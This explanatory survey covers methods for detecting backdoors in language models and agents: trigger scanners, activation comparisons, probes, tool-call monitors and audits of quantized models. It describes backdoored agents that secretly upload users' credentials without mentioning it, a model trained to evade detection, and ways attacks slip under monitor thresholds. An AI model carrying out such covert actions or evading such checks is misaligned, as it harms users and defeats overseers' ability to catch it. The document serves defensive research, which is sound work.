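In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to output part of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner prompts the model with special markers from its chat template and collects the output. If the model repeats poisoned examples, the output probably contains the trigger.

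The scanner then divides the text into short passages, adds each one to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two signs of a trigger. One is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The trigger's tokens attract attention to one another almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The other sign is that the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

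H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, and it falls to zero if a trigger makes one token certain.

The scanner ranks the passages by these signs and returns the most likely triggers. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor. It also doesn't need a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the planted behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights.

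The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code does not make the next token certain, and Microsoft reports that such triggers are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this in their own backdoored model and found that only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, which might still have used that sample.

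### How much a record of no false alarms proves

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a strong result for a method that requires no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

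If a scanner wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models, its chance of passing 13 in a row is (1 − f)¹³. With f = 20%, that chance is 5.5%, so even a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five could have achieved this record with a little luck. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f at which the chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21%. The table shows how the limit falls as testers check more clean models without a false alarm, and what it would mean for the 3,273,389 public model repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face in November 2026:

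| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False warnings at that rate across the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 674,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 33 |

The calculation assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those on the hub. A few well-known models chosen by researchers are not a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

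As with file scanners, most warnings would be false if attacks were rare. If 100 of the hub's models had backdoors of this kind, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean models would give 88 correct warnings and about 3,300 false ones.

A company checking one model before using it can tolerate many more false alarms than a hub. It can also test each warning, because the scanner outputs a likely trigger. If adding that text to ordinary requests makes the model misbehave, the company has confirmed the backdoor. If the model behaves normally, the warning was probably false, although the scanner may have found the wrong text in a model that does have a backdoor.

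The detection rate is uncertain for the same reason. With 5 misses in 41 models, the true miss rate could be as high as about 24%, even for backdoors like those tested.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

To look for hidden behaviour, Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean public model, which may belong to a different family, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

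The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how much their activity differs. For a prompt x, one of the two scores is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hᵢ, gᵢ))

where hᵢ and gᵢ are the activity of the suspect and the imitation in layer i. If they point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and that layer adds nothing to the score. The prompts with the highest scores show the tester which subjects to investigate.

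In one experiment, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues tested 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter ranked first, even though its prompts did not express the obsession needed to activate the backdoor. A tester who knew nothing about the backdoor would have had a good clue about where to look.

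They tested eight backdoored models, four of them from other researchers. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, their rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores may be somewhat inflated because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A large general collection would probably include such prompts too, but they would be harder to spot among thousands of others.

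The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it and the tester has no related subject to find. The comparison can also raise false alarms, since two honest developers may train their models to refuse different requests. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and each test requires fine-tuning a whole model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method by keeping its activity close to that of the clean model. This weakened the backdoor, which then worked in only 13% to 48% of cases. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but one result suggests that weakening the backdoor may be enough. In the version whose backdoor still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so a tester who read only the top ten would have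 missed it.

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known base, a tester can compare the two models' activity. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activity down into many separate features. One feature became strongly active only when the trigger was present, giving it 100% precision, but it detected only 25% of the triggered inputs.

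The figure is only 25% because Kumar counted a feature as active on just its top 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125. The trigger was in 500 inputs, so no feature could have been active on more than a quarter of them, and this one was better than the figure suggests. The result shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the model's activity, but Kumar chose the feature from thousands by checking which one best matched the known triggers. A real tester would not have those labels and would need another way to recognise the trace.

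### Monitoring a model while it works

A monitor can detect a backdoor when someone uses the trigger, even if the trigger was not known in advance. One kind uses a linear probe, which computes a warning score as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, with weights learned from examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied such probes to sleeper agents. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. This result is strong for those models, but an operator would have to choose a warning threshold without knowing how a new backdoor would score.

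Another kind of monitor checks what an agent is about to do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that behave normally until the date in their instructions reaches a chosen year. From then on, they carry out the user's request but also upload the user's credentials. The backdoor worked in at least 99.6% of cases with the trigger. In the main tests, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload, so a user who read only the replies would have had no reason to suspect it.

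Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier first labels the call safe, a warning or critical. If the call is critical, a language model acting as judge reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies it. The table shows the results for 10,007 calls:

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Average delay per call (ms) |
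|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100.00 | 16.35 | 4 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100.00 | 1.73 | 520 |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100.00 | 0.67 | 1,990 |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94 | 0.73 | 658 |

The judge makes the monitor much more practical by reducing false alarms. If an agent made 200 legitimate calls a day, the classifier alone would raise about 33 false alarms, and adding Qwen3.5-2B as judge would cut that to three or four. But a weak judge can do harm. The smallest one approved two malicious calls that the classifier had marked as critical.

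All the malicious calls contained the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor detected this command in many different conversations. It might do worse with a less obvious attack. In Liu and Yan's bank experiment, for example, a quantized agent copied account information into a payment. To catch this, a monitor would have to detect that the payment's contents were wrong, even if the user had asked for a payment.

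The monitor checks the version of the model that is running, so it makes no difference whether the backdoor was active from the start or became active through quantization, merging or fine-tuning. But it protects only against harmful actions. A monitor of tool calls does not detect biased advice, and it would probably allow an agent to save a program with a subtle security flaw.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried three other checks on the same agents. In the first, they raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and gave the agents ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the backdoored agents made the malicious call in 2.06% to 4.12% of cases. Agents trained only on the clean data never did so in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, 200 ordinary requests would have a 98% chance of producing at least one malicious call.

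The researchers knew which command to look for, which made false alarms almost impossible. In practice, a tester would have to recognise an unknown malicious call among the strange output that a high temperature produces. The monitor's classifier could help, but Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested it on other commands in this setting.

Their second check measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the base model. The largest shift was 2.20 times as great in the smaller backdoored model as in a clean model trained in the same way, and 1.46 times as great in the larger one. To make this comparison, the tester has to train a clean model in the same way as the suspect model, but a dishonest publisher could lie about how the suspect model was trained.

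The third check, a set of four safety and factuality benchmarks, did not distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues explain that benchmarks measure average behaviour, while the backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the trigger is present.

### When no input is the trigger

Testers who search for triggers assume that the right input will make the model misbehave. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that a backdoor can instead be activated by fine-tuning the model. Quantization and merging can also activate one.

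A trigger search changes the input but not the weights, so it may find nothing in a model that becomes harmful only when its weights change, such as through quantization. Once quantized, the model may misbehave on ordinary requests without needing a trigger, so a scanner that looks for one could pass the quantized version too.

Activation-matched fine-tuning has a related weakness, because it relies on the ordinary prompts used for training not setting off the hidden behaviour. If a quantized model mentions McDonald's in most of its answers, the imitation will learn to do the same, and the difference between the models will disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover behaviour that appears on common inputs.

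Because these backdoors have no trigger, they are also easier to find once they are active. The tester doesn't have to guess a secret phrase, but does have to run the modified model and measure the behaviour that has changed. A benchmark that measures average behaviour can miss SilentCall, but it can easily detect a sharp drop in how often a model writes secure code, as happened with the attacked StarCoder-3b.

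Testing in advance is feasible for quantization because only a few methods are in common use, and a user needs to test only the one they will run. For fine-tuning and merging, nobody can test every dataset or combination of models in advance, so the person who makes the change has to test the result. Some backdoors, such as those in Liu and Yan's agents and the SMOKE models, require both a modification and a trigger, so testers have to make the modification before they search for the trigger.

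### Older detectors on quantized models

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find in a quantized model. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted an ordinary backdoor in two image classifiers, one for everyday objects and one for traffic signs. They ran five older detectors on each model at full precision, 8-bit precision and simulated 4-bit precision.

Pandey and Ye tested five detectors at standard settings, without tuning them for their models. The overall detection rate fell from 20% in full precision to 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. The 20% was two successes in ten tests, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors (Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning) found nothing at any precision. The study is therefore evidence that quantization can defeat Neural Cleanse, but it provides little evidence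 about how quantization affects the other four, which had already failed in full precision.

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign every image to a given class. A class that needs an unusually small patch may be the attacker's target. On the full-precision object classifier, the target class needed a patch of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit version, every class needed a patch of the same size, 27.9.

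Pandey and Ye attribute this to the way Neural Cleanse searches. It improves the patch step by step, using the slope of the model's output to decide what to change. Rounding can make that output flat in some places and make it jump in others, so the slope gives little guidance. Identical results for all the classes suggest that the search stopped working, not that the backdoor became harder to distinguish. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed it in the object model, whose ordinary accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

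One recommendation is to run detectors before quantization. This is sensible for ordinary backdoors, which are already active in full precision, but it does not help with backdoors that quantization activates. Neural Cleanse missed such backdoors in the full-precision classifiers that Ma and colleagues built in 2021. A user relying on Neural Cleanse could therefore miss the backdoor when testing before quantization, and then get no useful result from testing the 8-bit version.

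### The cross-precision audit

The cross-precision audit by Li, Zhu and colleagues compares decisions before and after quantization. They designed it for LoRA adapters, but testers could make the same comparison for a complete model. It requires neither access to the weights' internal patterns nor knowledge of the attacker's target.

The tester first prepares questions with known acceptable answers and groups them, for example into safe and unsafe requests. The model answers every question twice, once in full precision and once with the exact quantization settings the user plans to use. Both runs use identical prompts, and the tester turns off random sampling so that chance does not change the answers.

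The audit counts a violation when an answer is acceptable in full precision but unacceptable after quantization. For each group c, the violation rate is

H(c) = violations in the group / questions in the group

The tester sets a tolerance for each group and rejects the model if any group exceeds it. With 60 questions and a tolerance of 12.5%, up to seven violations are acceptable.

Counting violations this way can reveal changes that don't affect overall accuracy. If quantization corrects ten old mistakes and introduces ten new ones, accuracy stays the same, but the audit records ten violations. Keeping the groups separate also prevents good results on safe requests from hiding a failure on unsafe ones.

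Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the audit on their three QHijack-LoRA adapters with five quantization methods. They used 60 questions per group and repeated each test with 100 sets of questions. The audit rejected the attacked adapter every time in 14 of the 15 combinations, and 99% of the time in the remaining one, content moderation with GPTQ. It wrongly rejected the clean financial adapter in 4% of tests with AWQ and the clean tool adapter in 1%, with no other false alarms.

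These rates show that the result seldom depended on which questions the tester chose. But the test included only three clean adapters, too few to show how often the audit would reject clean adapters in general. Repeating the test 100 times on one adapter does not show how results vary between adapters.

The tolerance was 12.5% for moderation but 50% for the financial and tool adapters. A stricter tolerance might have caused many more false alarms, because quantization alone can make a clean adapter much less accurate. With AWQ, the clean financial adapter's F1 score fell from 95.58 to 78.74. But with a tolerance of 50%, an attacker who changed 40% of the decisions in every group would pass the test.

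An attack on a narrow subject can also stay below the limit. Suppose a moderation adapter wrongly approves every request about controlled substances after quantization, but only six of the 60 unsafe questions concern that subject. The violation rate is 10%, so the adapter passes if the tolerance is 12.5%. If none of the questions concern controlled substances, the rate may be zero. A separate group of questions for each forbidden subject would expose the attack, provided the tester included the right subject. The tool-choice test covered only the eight most common eligible tools, so it would not have revealed an attack on a rarer one.

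Li, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an adapter that fails the audit on the quantized base, using up to 256 trusted examples, reduced the average attack success rate to 5.93% or less on all three tasks. A user who changes the quantization settings has to repeat the audit, because the backdoor may respond differently.

The audit is easiest to apply to decisions with clear right answers, such as a safety label or the choice of a tool. Open-ended answers are harder to compare, since ordinary rounding can change a model's wording without making the answer worse. The tester has to decide in advance which differences count as violations. If the tester checks only factual accuracy, the audit will pass a quantized model that answers correctly and then recommends McDonald's.
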